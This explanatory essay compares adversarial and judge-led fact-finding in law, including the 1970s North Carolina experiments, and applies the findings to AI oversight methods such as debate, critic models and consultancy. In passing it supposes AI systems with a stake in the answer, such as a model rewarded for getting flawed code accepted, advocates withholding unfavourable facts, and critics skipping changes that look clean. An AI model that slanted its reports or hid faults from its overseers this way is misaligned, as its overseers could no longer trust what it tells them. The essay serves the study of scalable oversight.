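# Adversarial and Judge-Led Fact-Finding as Evidence about AI Critics

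## Two ways to establish facts, and two ways to check an AI's answer

Courts, agencies and other organisations have two main ways of settling a disputed question of fact. In an adversarial procedure, opposed parties gather and present the evidence, and a largely passive judge decides between them. In an inquisitorial, or judge-led, procedure, a neutral official directs the gathering and questioning of evidence and usually decides as well. Trials in the United States and the United Kingdom tend to be more adversarial, while those in Germany and France tend to be more judge-led. Lawyers have argued for well over a century about which procedure gets closer to the truth.

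People who supervise AI systems now face a similar choice. When a model writes a report or a program, they can have one evaluator check it, or they can have another model argue against it. Psychologists, economists and lawyers have studied the human version of this choice for decades, and their results are relevant to the AI version to the extent that the two are alike. "Judge" here means anyone who decides the facts, including a jury or an AI model.

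### One car crash, tried twice

Murray, in *A Comparative Law Experiment*, describes how a Harvard Law School seminar tried the same simulated case under both procedures in the spring of 1997. In the case, a car carrying a student, Raymond Cluney, hit a car that Alfrieda Borak had driven out of a side street with a stop sign. Cluney fractured a vertebra and sued Borak, who was certain that she had stopped. A neighbour, Christina Godard, had seen a car roll into the intersection without stopping, but she had turned to go indoors before the crash. The driver of the car Cluney was in, whom nobody sued, admitted to the police that he had been driving at fifty miles an hour in a twenty-five zone.

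In an adversarial trial, Cluney's lawyer would go over Godard's account with her beforehand, then call her as a witness and ask short questions that bring out the failure to stop. Borak's lawyer would cross-examine her, perhaps on how long she watched, and emphasize the fifty miles an hour as much as possible, since Cluney's lawyer has no reason to dwell on it. Damaska, comparing the two modes in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), sees the essence of this arrangement as the presentation of facts in two alternating one-sided accounts to a passive decision-maker, here the judge and jury. The judge may ask a question that plainly needs an answer, but a judge who intervenes too much risks a reversal on appeal.

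Under the judge-led procedure, Godard is not a witness for either side. The judge has already read a dossier that summarises what each witness knows, because questioning a witness usefully requires some idea of the case. The judge asks Godard to tell the story in her own words, interrupting only to clarify or to bring her back to the point, and then asks her about the speeding as well as the stop sign. The lawyers may add questions at the end, when most of the information is already out. A lawyer who had rehearsed Godard's testimony would have come close to committing a criminal offence. The two sides argue against each other only after the judge has heard the evidence.

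Murray used the same students as witnesses and fact-finders in both trials. But the lawyers in the jury trial started with the full pretrial file, including depositions, while the lawyers in the German-style trial had only their own client's materials and public records such as the police report. So even this comparison changed more than who asked the questions, and Murray did not conclude from one simple case that either system is better. Damaska thought the style of questioning was a minor difference compared with who controls which facts are in dispute and who collects the evidence. Parties to an adversarial trial can agree to leave a fact out, whereas a judge-led criminal court must look into everything relevant to the charge.

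Real legal systems mix adversarial and judge-led fact-finding. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which applies the distinction to moderators of online communities, describes legal systems as a spectrum with no pure case at either end. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) also say the systems are not mutually exclusive, and attribute their differences to history, institutions and the structure of the law. Written rules can also differ from practice. Damaska noted that the German Code of Criminal Procedure had permitted cross-examination since 1877, but that in practice nobody used it.

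### Deciding too early, and hiding evidence

The classic argument that opposed advocates help a judge find the truth comes from Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor. Fuller did most of the work for a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the country's law schools, which published its statement on lawyers' responsibilities in 1958. Ariens (2023) tells this history in *Lon L. Fuller and the 1969 ABA Code of Professional Responsibility*, and Freedman (1998) reprints the key passage in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*. Fuller argued that anyone who hears evidence needs a tentative theory of the case to tell what is relevant. Early on, a familiar pattern seems to emerge, and even a diligent, unprejudiced judge labels the case accordingly. The judge then pays less attention to evidence that contradicts the label. Fuller saw adversarial presentation as the only effective remedy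 for this tendency to "judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar", because each advocate keeps arguing for a rival theory until the hearing ends.

Damaska granted much of this, including that a judge who has read the file will form hypotheses and will probably be more receptive to testimony that fits them. Freedman cites Bostjan Zupancic, who clerked for investigating magistrates in Ljubljana and found that guilt became the starting hypothesis when the file held only a police report and a prosecutor's request.

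Freedman also separates Fuller's thesis, which is about the judge, from one of his own, which is about the advocates. Someone trying to win a case has a reason to keep looking for evidence after a neutral investigator would have stopped. If Fuller is right, hearing two advocates present a fixed set of facts should already help the judge, whereas if the benefit comes from the advocates' incentive to search, opposition helps only when there is evidence left to find. Psychologists at the University of North Carolina tested both ideas in the 1970s.

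The usual objection to adversarial fact-finding is that advocates hide things. Marvin Frankel had been a federal trial judge for nine years when he gave the lecture that became *The Search for Truth* (Frankel, 1975). He argued that an advocate's job is to win without breaking the law, and that a considerable share of the lawyers in court at any given time can't win if the truth comes out. So they leave things out, and the court rarely learns what. The techniques they use to expose a liar also make an honest witness look shifty. The judge can't repair much by stepping in, because a judge without a file sees the case from "a peak of Olympian ignorance". Damaska adds that lawyers can also distort testimony unintentionally, because witnesses who rehearse with a lawyer may fill gaps in their memory with what the lawyer seems to expect, and later mistake the additions for real memories.

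Frankel also remarked that historians and doctors do not look for facts this way. Freedman answered that a scientist testing a cure eventually finds out whether it works, whereas a court can rarely be certain that its verdict was true. That answer is a little awkward for anyone who wants to apply courtroom methods to AI, because much of what AI systems produce, such as programs, is more like a cure than a verdict in that people can test whether it works.

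### Answers that nobody can check directly

A program may be definitely right or wrong even if the person who has to approve it cannot tell which. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how a human can supervise them. A person can demonstrate some tasks. There are others, such as a robot's backflip, that a person cannot do but can recognise when done well. Supervision is harder still when an output has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to judge that claim either, and the claim may have flaws of its own.

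Irving and colleagues followed this regress to its end and proposed debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question before a human judge. The models state their answers and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the winner, for instance the one that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical question in each setting. In their example, the debaters are choosing a holiday, and one says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees one line of argument rather than all the considerations, and each debater has an incentive to find the strongest reply at every step.

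In the mathematics behind the idea, the judge is a procedure H that returns true or false in time that grows polynomially with the size of the question. Alone, the judge can settle questions of the form H(q), the class P. If a model supplies an answer x for the judge to check, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), the class NP. With an opponent, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that some claim x survives every objection y. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, best play settles every question in PSPACE, a class that contains the others.

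Counting the primes below a very large number shows how such a weak judge can do this. One debater states the total for the whole range and for its lower half. If the overall total is false, the figure for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent says which. They keep halving the disputed range until only one number is left. The judge, who has only had to add and subtract until now, tests whether that number is prime.

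Irving and colleagues called these results analogies. One gap was that the honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave randomly. The experiment in the 2018 paper was small. Two programs competed to influence the answer of an image classifier that received only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The experiment used no human judges or verbal arguments, but experimenters have since tried both.

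### One code change, several ways to check it

Suppose a model rewrites part of a shop's payment system. The change is 4,000 lines long and passes the tests, but one function has a fault. If the connection drops at the wrong moment, the program retries the payment and charges the customer twice.

A single evaluator is one person or model that examines the output and accepts or rejects it, without an assigned opponent. Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, compares a court's judge, who must hear proofs and arguments, with the judge at a livestock fair, who may listen to the exhibitors or not. Like the judge at the fair, a single evaluator can decide without hearing arguments, though it can also investigate, as a judge-led court does.

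A critic is an AI model assigned to find faults in another model's output and argue that they are real. It might report that the retry can charge twice, so the judge reads thirty lines instead of 4,000. It might also report a fault that does not exist, which is called a false alarm. Rejecting a correct answer is also called a false alarm.

In a debate, one model argues that the change is safe to release and the other argues that it is not. The opponent raises the retry. The defender replies that each payment carries a unique number, so the bank will refuse a duplicate. The opponent answers that the program makes a new number on every retry. The judge then only has to check whether it does.

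*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compares debate with consultancy, in which one AI model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In the assigned form, the experimenter chooses the answer, which is wrong half the time, so half of the judges of this change would hear a fluent case for releasing it. In the open form, the model chooses its own answer. Critique-based oversight means supervising AI outputs by having other AI systems argue against them before a judge. It includes critics and debate but not consultancy, because nobody in consultancy argues against the model.

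Organisations used human critics long before AI critics existed. In devil's advocacy, a group assigns someone to argue against a proposal, whatever that person believes. Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the opposing view. A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan, judgement or system to expose its weaknesses.

### Where the courtroom comparison is loose

| | Adversarial court | AI oversight |
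|---|---|---|
| Parties | Two litigants | Two rival answers, or an output and the objections to it |
| Advocates | Their lawyers | Debaters, a critic or a consultant |
| Judge | A judge or jury | A person or an AI model |
| Evidence | Witnesses, documents | The output, its sources, test runs |
| Reward | Fees, reputation, the client's win | A training reward for winning, or only an instruction |

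An AI output such as a code change differs from a litigant like Cluney, who had a broken back and remembered what he saw from the rear seat, because it has no stake in the result and no memory of events. Freedman's main defence of the adversary system, that it protects the dignity and rights of the individual against the state, therefore does not apply. Only the narrower claim about finding the truth carries over.

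The same model can also write the code, attack it, defend it and judge it. Unlike the lawyers in the German-style trial of *Cluney v. Borak*, who had different clients and different files, copies of one model have the same training and quite possibly the same blind spots, so a critic may miss what the writer missed. In court, one participant normally knows something relevant that the judge or the opponent does not. This may not be true of the copies, since two debaters who read the same code know the same things and only the judge lacks that knowledge. Irving and colleagues let debaters show the judge small pieces of material too large to read whole, provided the pieces cannot be faked, but debate is not useful when the evidence that would settle the question stays hidden.

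Lawyers and AI critics can also differ in whether they are rewarded for winning. An advocate has a reward or an instruction to win for one side, whatever the truth, and a lawyer usually has both. In the 2018 proposal, the models learn by winning and losing debates, and after training they can answer without a debate. A critic that only has an instruction plays the same role as a lawyer but isn't rewarded for winning.

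Some questions are not suited to a contest between two sides. Fuller's examples include dividing a collection of paintings between two museums, where the right place for each painting depends on where all the others go. He called such problems polycentric and compared them to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension throughout. Two sides can readily dispute the double charge, but whether 4,000 lines are well designed is probably too polycentric a question for that.

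### Five yardsticks

Researchers who compare procedures have measured different things, and a result on one measure should not be read as a result on another. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. Evidence uncovered is the amount of relevant material that reaches the judge. Resistance to prior bias is how little the verdict depends on what the judge expected beforehand. Resource use covers time, money and computation. Perceived fairness is whether people think the procedure treated them properly.

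Suppose ten of a hundred code changes are faulty. A single evaluator catches five and passes everything else, so 95 of its verdicts are correct. With a critic's help, a judge catches nine, but the critic also persuades the judge to reject twelve sound changes, so only 87 verdicts are correct. The critic helps the judge find more faults but lowers overall accuracy. A company might still want the critic if a missed fault could charge customers twice. Damaska made the same distinction for courts, where reducing false convictions is a different aim from reducing the total number of errors.

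Damaska was equally firm about bias, arguing that a judge who resists an expectation of guilt may be resisting a correct one. Even well-informed lawyers disagree about which system gives courts more evidence. Damaska thought that judge-led criminal courts probably receive somewhat more information, though perhaps less reliable information. Freedman cites Benjamin Kaplan's study of German civil courts, which found their search for facts "neither broad nor vigorous". Kaplan thought that American courts got to see more.

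The procedure people see as fairer may even be the less accurate one. Wang and colleagues summarise earlier research as finding that people often regard adversarial procedures as fairer, while judge-led ones are aimed more strongly at finding the truth, though both depend heavily on local rules. The effort a procedure takes is the easiest measure to overlook. Murray had the student lawyers log their hours. For AI, the equivalent is computation. Two debaters and a judge use more of it than one evaluator reading once, so a win for debate is only weak evidence that debate is the better method unless the single evaluator was given the same amount of computation.

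## The North Carolina experiments on bias and evidence gathering

Psychologist John Thibaut, law professor Laurens Walker and graduate student Allan Lind made up the North Carolina group. In 1972 they tested Fuller's argument by keeping the evidence the same and changing only who presented it. In 1973 they tested Freedman's by letting the lawyers decide how much evidence to look for and how much of it to pass on.

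### Fifty facts, read out by one person or two

In the 1972 experiment, which Thibaut, Walker and Lind published as *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking*, panels of college students acted as judges. They had to decide whether a man who used force against an attacker in a tavern brawl had acted in lawful self-defence. Damaska reports that the experimenters wrote fifty short statements of fact, scaled so that twenty-five suggested lawful self-defence and twenty-five suggested the opposite.

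Half of the students came to the case expecting guilt. According to Diamond and Zeisel, a psychologist and a sociologist of law who reviewed the group's book *Procedural Justice* in 1977, the experimenters created this expectation by reading these students a series of other cases, in most of which the same kind of act was unlawful. The other half started without that expectation.

Each panel then heard all fifty statements. In the adversarial version, one student sat at a table marked "prosecution" and read the damaging facts, and another sat at a table marked "defense" and read the helpful ones. In the other version, one student read all fifty, still sorted into a damaging block and a helpful block. The experimenters also varied which block came first.

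Among students with no implanted expectation, the number of readers made no statistically significant difference to the verdicts. Among those who expected guilt, panels that heard one reader convicted significantly more often than panels that heard two. Thibaut, Walker and Lind concluded that the adversarial form "apparently counteracts judge or juror bias", a passage Freedman quotes, and they took this as support for Fuller.

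The experimenters also measured opinions halfway through. The gap between the one-reader and two-reader versions was widest among biased judges who had so far heard only the damaging facts. Neither version had yet presented any facts for the defendant, so those facts can't explain the gap. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that a judge who knows the speaker is a prosecutor expects some slant and discounts what they hear, whereas a judge who thinks the speaker is balanced is less critical. Knowing that a second speaker will follow may also make a judge discount the first. The halfway result therefore doesn't need Fuller's explanation, since it fits the much simpler one that the judges knew whose side the speaker was on.

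The order of the blocks also mattered. The side that spoke last had more influence, which counts against Fuller's worry that first impressions stick. Later work has not settled whether early or late evidence has more influence. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, kept the structure of a real criminal trial and found that early evidence had the greater effect. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* summarises a more recent mock trial in which jurors who had seen only the evidence of guilt leaned strongly towards conviction at the halfway point. By the end, 32% of them convicted, compared with 40% of jurors who had seen the evidence in a balanced order. The experimenters had expected an initial leaning to make early evidence count for more, but found no support for that.

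### More like closing speeches than a trial

Damaska accepted the 1972 results but argued that they did not concern fact-finding, because nobody in the experiment had to establish a fact. The readers announced the fifty statements, and the judges were given no reason to doubt them and only had to apply a rule about self-defence. To Damaska this looked more like closing arguments than the presentation of evidence. Judge-led systems already let the two sides argue against each other at that stage, so the experiment had compared one reader with two at the point where the real systems differ least.

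No judge questioned anyone, either, and Damaska argued that a judge-led procedure loses every advantage it might have if the judge doesn't ask questions. The students in both versions listened to facts that someone else had already sorted into two groups. Thibaut, Walker and Lind knew that their judges were passive but still thought their version was a "considerable movement" towards the pure models.

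The case also had no correct verdict, so nobody could say whether the students who overcame their bias were more accurate. Damaska thought the even split of the facts made the case peculiar. He compared it to Buridan's donkey, which stands between two equal haystacks and needs a push before it can move. An expectation of guilt provides such a push, and it would presumably matter less if the facts favored one side. He also suspected that the difference between one reader and two might disappear if the experimenters told the judges to convict only when they had no reasonable doubt.

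He could conclude only that, in a close case where the facts are already established, two speakers summing up offset a judge's expectation of guilt better than one does.

Damaska proposed a better experiment. The experimenters would film a staged crime, such as a drunk driver killing someone, and list every fact that a careful viewer could observe. Witnesses would watch the film, and the experimenters might plant a false witness among them. In some trials a judge would question the witnesses directly, perhaps with a short file on what each witness had seen. In others, two lawyers would prepare their own witnesses and examine them before a silent judge. Half of the judges would first watch clips that gave them a preconception about such events. Each judge would then list their findings, which the experimenters could check against the film. He thought the difficulty would be finding people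 in America who could both question witnesses well and decide the case.

That design has a known truth and a judge who investigates, both of which the 1972 experiment lacked. Experiments on AI debate usually have a known truth too, because researchers can choose questions with known answers.

### Paying for facts

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) shifted the focus from the judge to the lawyers. They set out to test several claims, including Freedman's that partisan investigation by both sides maximises the likelihood that "all relevant facts will be ferreted out".

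The researchers recruited 104 first-year law students, who took part two at a time in separate cubicles. The case was another tavern fight. Two old friends, Adams and Zemp, had begun to gamble heavily together and met to talk about it. Zemp knocked Adams to the floor and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The students acted as lawyers and had five chances to buy any number of facts about the case. Each new fact cost more points than the one before, because the facts a real lawyer finds later usually take more work. The students believed that their pay depended partly on the points they had left. They then chose which facts to send to the judge.

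The experimenters made half of the students advocates, who were to advance one party's interests and whose pay depended partly on the verdict. The other half were neutral investigators. They were to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and the verdict did not affect their pay. Each student also heard which of these roles the other lawyer had. Finally, the experimenters controlled the evidence, so that 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought favoured that student's side. (For two neutrals, the experimenters picked a side arbitrarily.)

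The students bought the following numbers of facts on average:

| Role of the student | Role of the other lawyer | 25% favourable | 50% favourable | 75% favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 19.0 | 21.6 | 23.5 |
| Neutral | Advocate | 21.5 | 23.6 | 22.5 |
| Advocate | Neutral | 24.5 | 22.4 | 19.5 |
| Advocate | Advocate | 27.5 | 19.6 | 17.0 |

When only a quarter of the facts favoured their side, advocates bought about 26 facts and neutrals about 20, a significant difference. When the evidence was balanced or favourable, advocates bought slightly fewer facts than neutrals, but the differences were not significant. Lind and colleagues explain that neutral investigators stop once they are confident about what happened, whereas advocates want to win the verdict, so they have little reason to pay for more facts when they are already ahead but badly need the next favourable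 fact when they are behind.

Using advocates therefore changed who searched more than it changed the total amount of searching. In a lopsided case with two advocates, the advocate for the weak side bought 27.5 facts and the advocate for the strong side bought 17.0, for a total of 44.5. Two neutrals with the same evidence bought 42.5. When the evidence was balanced, the two advocates bought fewer facts than the two neutrals, 39.2 compared with 43.2.

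The judge did not receive more facts from advocates either. Lind and colleagues grouped the students into pairs and counted the different facts each pair sent on, counting a fact once if both lawyers sent it. The averages ran from 18.1 for two advocates with lopsided evidence to 20.3 for an advocate and a neutral with balanced evidence, and none of the differences was reliable. This counts against the general claim that partisan lawyers bring out more facts. Freedman still reads the study as support for that claim, partly because he thinks it shows that advocates are less likely than neutrals to stop gathering evidence too early. The purchase figures support him only for advocates who were losing, since the others stopped at about the same point as the neutrals, or a little sooner.

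### What the advocates held back

Advocates reported almost none of the facts that hurt their client. Lind and colleagues measured this slant with an index that is 0 when a lawyer reports the same mix of facts they found and 1 when the lawyer slants the mix as far as possible. Neutrals averaged between 0.01 and 0.15, compared with 0.81 to 0.97 for advocates.

Advocates slanted their evidence a little less when they faced another advocate. Freedman takes this as a sign that a partisan opponent makes a lawyer more candid. Diamond and Zeisel think the lawyer may expect the opponent to bring out the damaging fact anyway and prefer to mention it first, as defence lawyers do when they ask their own client about a criminal record. Lind and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that advocates in a real contest want to win so badly that they mistake unfavourable facts for favourable ones.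 They have some evidence for this. The advocates who overestimated how many of the facts favoured them also passed on more unfavourable facts (the correlation was −0.60). If Lind and colleagues are right, the judge received less slanted evidence only because opposition made the advocates misjudge their own case.

### How 25–75 becomes 36–64

Advocates changed the balance of the evidence rather than the amount. If a quarter of the facts the lawyers find favour Adams and three quarters favour Zemp, two neutral investigators give the judge about the same mix, while two advocates give the judge about 36% for Adams and 64% for Zemp.

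Almost all of the extra 11 points come from the losing side working harder. Adams's advocate buys 27.5 facts, of which a quarter, or about 7, are helpful. Zemp's advocate buys only 17, but three quarters, about 13, are helpful. If each sends only the helpful facts, the judge receives 7 for Adams and 13 for Zemp, a 35–65 split that is close to what the experimenters observed. If both advocates had bought 20 facts, the judge would have received 5 and 15, which is 25–75 again.

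Lind and colleagues see this as a safeguard against sampling error, because the facts that lawyers happen to find first may not be typical of all the facts in the case. Neutral investigators pass an unrepresentative sample on to the judge unchanged, while two advocates shift it towards an even balance. But advocates shift a representative sample just as much, and this misleads the judge. Lind and colleagues concede in a footnote that the full strength of the favoured party's claim will not be evident in that case.

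The next table compares the procedures when the facts the lawyers find are split 25–75. The last two columns give the gap, in percentage points, between the balance of the facts the judge sees and the balance of all the facts.

| Who investigates | What the judge sees (Adams–Zemp) | Gap if the truth is 50–50 | Gap if the truth is 25–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutrals | 25–75 | 25 | 0 |
| Two advocates | 36–64 | 14 | 11 |
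| Advocate for Adams and a neutral | 33–67 | 17 | 8 |
| Advocate for Zemp and a neutral | 12–88 | 38 | 13 |

If these are the only two possibilities, two advocates give the judge a more accurate picture on average than neutrals do when more than half of the lopsided samples are unlucky. At exactly half, the average gap is 12.5 points for both. Below half, neutrals give the more accurate picture.

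The chance of a lopsided sample depends on how many facts it contains and where they come from. If the facts in a balanced case turned up at random, a given side would get a quarter or less of the first four facts about 31% of the time, but a quarter or less of the first twenty only about 2% of the time. The students bought roughly twenty facts each, so chance alone would seldom mislead them that badly. But real evidence does not turn up at random. A file that starts with a police report can stay lopsided for a long time, and advocates are more useful in such cases.

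The advocates in the experiment also did not know whether their sample was unlucky. The experimenters fixed the mix of facts, so the later facts a student bought were no better than the early ones. The losing side bought more facts from the same mix and withheld the unfavorable ones. This helps the losing side, and whether it corrects an error depends on whether that side is right. In a real investigation, the extra search might turn up something that changes the conclusion, but the experiment could not show that.

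### One advocate facing a neutral

The mixed pairs, with an advocate on one side and a neutral investigator on the other, are in some ways the most relevant to AI critics. They shifted the evidence towards the advocate's side every time, by roughly ten points. Balanced evidence reached the judge as 60–40 in the advocate's favour. Evidence that was 25–75 against the advocate became 33–67, and evidence that was 75–25 in the advocate's favour became 88–12. Two advocates did not skew balanced evidence and helped only the weaker side when it was uneven, but a single advocate helped their own side even when it was far ahead.

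This happens because the advocate sends every fact that helps their own side and the neutral sends a fair sample of facts for both sides, so nobody makes a special effort for the other party. Lind and colleagues thought this arrangement resembled German criminal courts, where the defence lawyer is partisan and the prosecutor is less so. They suggested that it suits a society that wants to give defendants a constant advantage whatever the evidence.

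A critic that reports to a judge, with nobody assigned to defend the output, is much like the lone advocate. It has a reason to report every apparent fault but none to mention what is sound. This bias is useful only to someone who considers a missed fault worse than a false alarm. Adding a defender, as debate does, should remove the bias when the evidence is balanced, but on these figures debate would still favour the side with the weaker evidence when it is not.

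### One case per lawyer, and a caricature of European courts

Diamond and Zeisel thought both experiments showed "this type of research at its best", but they doubted that real lawyers would behave like the students, because each student had only one case. A public defender with a heavy caseload may respond to bad early evidence by seeking a plea bargain and spending the time on a case that looks easier to win. Diamond and Zeisel attributed this problem to the experiments' design, not to the use of a laboratory, and suggested giving each student a series of cases. An AI critic given a fixed amount of computation for one code change is in the same position as the students. A critic that has to spread its effort over a thousand changes, and is rewarded for finding as many faults as it can, may do better to skip the changes that look clean.

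More broadly, they objected that the experimenters had exaggerated the difference between the two systems. In European courts, lawyers for the two sides suggest most of the evidence, and in American courts a strong judge sometimes takes over the questioning. The judge-led versions in *Procedural Justice* were at times "only parodies of the real world", so outperforming them proves little about actual courts. The best procedure might lie between the extremes, in a range the group had not tested. The 1973 study modeled its two neutral lawyers on the Soviet criminal court, which few defenders of judge-led procedure would choose as their example.

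Freedman called the criticism of the 1972 experiment "devastating" but thought that the later studies had avoided its mistakes. He is right in one important respect, because the 1973 students did search for facts at their own expense, and researchers can count the facts they bought without knowing the correct verdict. But that experiment has no active judge either. It ends when the lawyers have chosen their facts and filled in a questionnaire.

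Peter Brett, a law professor who critiqued the 1972 study, thought the main advantage of a judge-led procedure is that the judge can look for material neither side wants to present. Freedman replied that a judge who can follow every lead can also choose to pursue only the most promising one. Neither of the North Carolina experiments could settle this disagreement, because neither gave the judge anything to look for.

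According to Crombag's *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (2003), Thibaut and Walker claimed from the whole series of experiments that the adversarial procedure is better at establishing the facts as well as at combating bias. That claim went well beyond their evidence, and they soon took a different position. MacCoun (1998), a review of research on biased interpretation of evidence, describes a theory of procedure they published in 1978. They recommended neutral investigation for "truth conflicts", in which the parties share an interest in finding the correct answer. They recommended opposed advocates for conflicts of interest, in which one party's gain is the other's loss and the aim is a just settlement rather than the truth. Checking a code change looks like a truth conflict, since everyone at the company wants to know whether it works. On that theory, a single evaluator should check it.

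But the theory assumes that the people investigating have no stake in the answer, and a model that earned its reward by getting its code accepted would have one. MacCoun also says that many scientific disputes mix the theory's two kinds of conflict. He points out that courts have features science often lacks: everyone knows that the lawyers are partisan, both sides are present, and rules determine who must prove what and who decides. In many cases the truth also lies at one of the two positions or between them. A company can supply most of these conditions for a pair of AI models by giving them roles and a judge. It can't guarantee that the truth lies at or between the models' positions, because they may argue about the double charge while the serious fault is in a function that neither mentions.

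The result about effort withstands the criticism best. People with a reason to win search harder when the evidence is against them, at least when they have only one case to think about. The shift from 25–75 to 36–64 follows almost arithmetically from that extra searching. The result about bias holds in Damaska's narrower form, for close cases in which nobody disputes the facts.

For AI oversight, the two results together predict that a critic adds most when the first evidence is lopsided or the judge is already inclined to accept the output. The change to the payment system meets both conditions, because it passes its tests and a judge who has seen a hundred good changes from the same model will probably expect another. A critic that is rewarded only for finding a real fault starts at a disadvantage, like the advocate with 25% of the facts, and has a reason to keep looking after a single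 evaluator would have stopped. If the tests gave mixed results and the judge had no prior expectation, the same critic should make much less difference.

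## Which procedure people find fair, and whether fairness tracks accuracy

Thibaut and Walker had another reason to prefer adversarial procedure, unrelated to how many facts the lawyers found. In the last part of their 1975 book, *Procedural Justice*, they asked people what they thought of a procedure after going through it or when choosing one. The answers favoured adversarial procedure more consistently than the results on bias and searching did. But a procedure can seem fair without being accurate, and some participants had trouble distinguishing fairness from accuracy.

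### On trial for business espionage

In one of these experiments, which Diamond and Zeisel summarise, the experimenters accused participants of illegal business espionage. They led some participants to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and told the rest nothing about their guilt. Each participant then went through an adversarial or a judge-led trial and heard a verdict. Afterwards, the participants and observers who had only watched rated their satisfaction and the fairness of the procedure. Both the participants and the observers preferred the adversarial trial.

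A similar experiment, *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts*, is more relevant to accuracy. The 111 participants, all male undergraduates, believed they faced a charge they knew they were innocent of. After an adversarial or a non-adversarial trial, the experimenters told them they had been found innocent or guilty. Students who had gone through the adversarial trial thought the verdict was fairer and more satisfying than the other students did, and they also thought it was more accurate and less biased.

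That last result is odd, because every student already knew the right answer. If both groups heard the same mix of verdicts, the type of trial should not have affected how accurate the verdicts seemed. The students' accuracy ratings probably partly reflected their satisfaction with the trial.

### Two lawyers, and a say in the case

An adversarial trial differs from a judge-led one in several ways, so Thibaut and Walker's group tried to find out which differences people liked. They varied whether there were two lawyers or one, whether a lawyer worked for the client or the court, and whether the client or the court chose the lawyer. Each adversarial feature increased participants' satisfaction by the same amount, but only the presence of a second lawyer affected observers' satisfaction.

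The group also compared a very active judge with a very passive one in an adversarial trial. They expected participants to feel less control under an active judge, but the judge's behaviour had no effect on how just the trial seemed. Damaska had complained that the judges in the bias experiment never asked a question. On this evidence, a judge can ask questions without making an adversarial trial seem less fair.

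Thibaut and Walker explained people's preferences by who holds two kinds of control, decision control and process control. *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (Sevier 2020) describes decision control as the power to determine the outcome, and process control as the power to develop and select the information on which the decision will rest, including what the investigation looks for. Two people who bargain keep both kinds of control, and a purely judge-led court takes both away. An adversarial court takes control of the decision but leaves the parties most of the control over the process.

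The opening experiments in *Procedural Justice* suggested that people are more willing to let a third party decide when they are competing, when time is short or when there is a standard for settling the matter. Diamond and Zeisel were sceptical, because the rules prohibited compromise, while most real lawsuits end in a settlement.

People want process control partly because presenting their own case improves their chance of winning. But Sevier reports that they value a chance to give their opinion even when they are told explicitly that it will not affect the outcome. The legal psychologist Tom Tyler explains this with the group-value model, in which people infer their standing in their community from how an authority treats them. Being heard with respect therefore matters to them even if they lose.

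Self-interest still affects which procedure people choose. The researchers borrowed an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who defined just principles as those people would choose without knowing their own advantages. They gave some students the stronger evidence in a dispute and others the weaker, and left a third group uncertain which side they would be on. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, in *Procedure*, report that all three groups liked the adversarial procedure best. But students with the stronger evidence liked judge-led procedures more than students with the weaker evidence did, and liked adversarial procedure and bargaining less.

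The students with weaker evidence judged their interests correctly, because two advocates help the side that is behind. In the group's experiment on searching, they turned a 25–75 balance of evidence into 36–64. The uncertain students, who had no side to protect, also considered procedures fair if they seemed to favour the disadvantaged party while giving both sides access. So people may consider a procedure fair partly because it gives the weaker side a better chance, which improves accuracy only when the evidence against that side is misleading.

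### Students in Hamburg, and a Dutch exception

Lind, Erickson and colleagues (1978) tested whether American students simply prefer the kind of trial they know. In *Reactions to Procedural Models for Adjudicative Conflict Resolution*, they asked 178 university students in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany to rate four procedures, which ranged from an inquisitorial judge, through one or two investigators, to opposing lawyers. About half the students imagined being the defendant and half the plaintiff. Students generally preferred the procedures that gave the parties more control, and not only in the United States and Britain, where courts are adversarial. Diamond and Zeisel, who doubted much else in the book, called this result "impressive".

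But in all four procedures, somebody other than the disputants made the decision. LaTour and colleagues presented a longer list of twelve procedures, from a judge with complete control to bargaining with nobody else present, to 128 students in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and 128 in Hamburg. The case was another fight between Adams and Zemp, with ten statements favouring Zemp and four favouring Adams, and the winner would receive five dollars. Half of the students at each site rated how much they would like to use each procedure.

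The Chapel Hill students liked the adversarial procedure best and bargaining least. The Hamburg students preferred mediation with a representative for each side, and liked a single court investigator with an active judge least. They disliked letting a third party decide, and even the Hamburg law students who played the third party disliked it. LaTour and colleagues speculated that young Germans distrusted authority because of the country's history before 1945. But if a third party had to decide, students in both cities preferred the adversarial procedure. The four-country result therefore holds for courts, but it doesn't mean that Germans preferred adversarial trials to every other way of settling a dispute.

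The remaining students rated the procedures on fifteen characteristics, including fairness and the probability of reaching the decision closest to the truth. LaTour and colleagues placed the procedures on a three-dimensional map and calculated the direction in which each characteristic increased. By their figures, the directions for fairness and truth are only about 25 degrees apart. An angle of 0 degrees would mean that the two rise together, and 90 degrees that they are unrelated. The students had not seen any of the procedures in use, so they had little basis for judging which were accurate. They seem to have assumed that a fair procedure would also be accurate.

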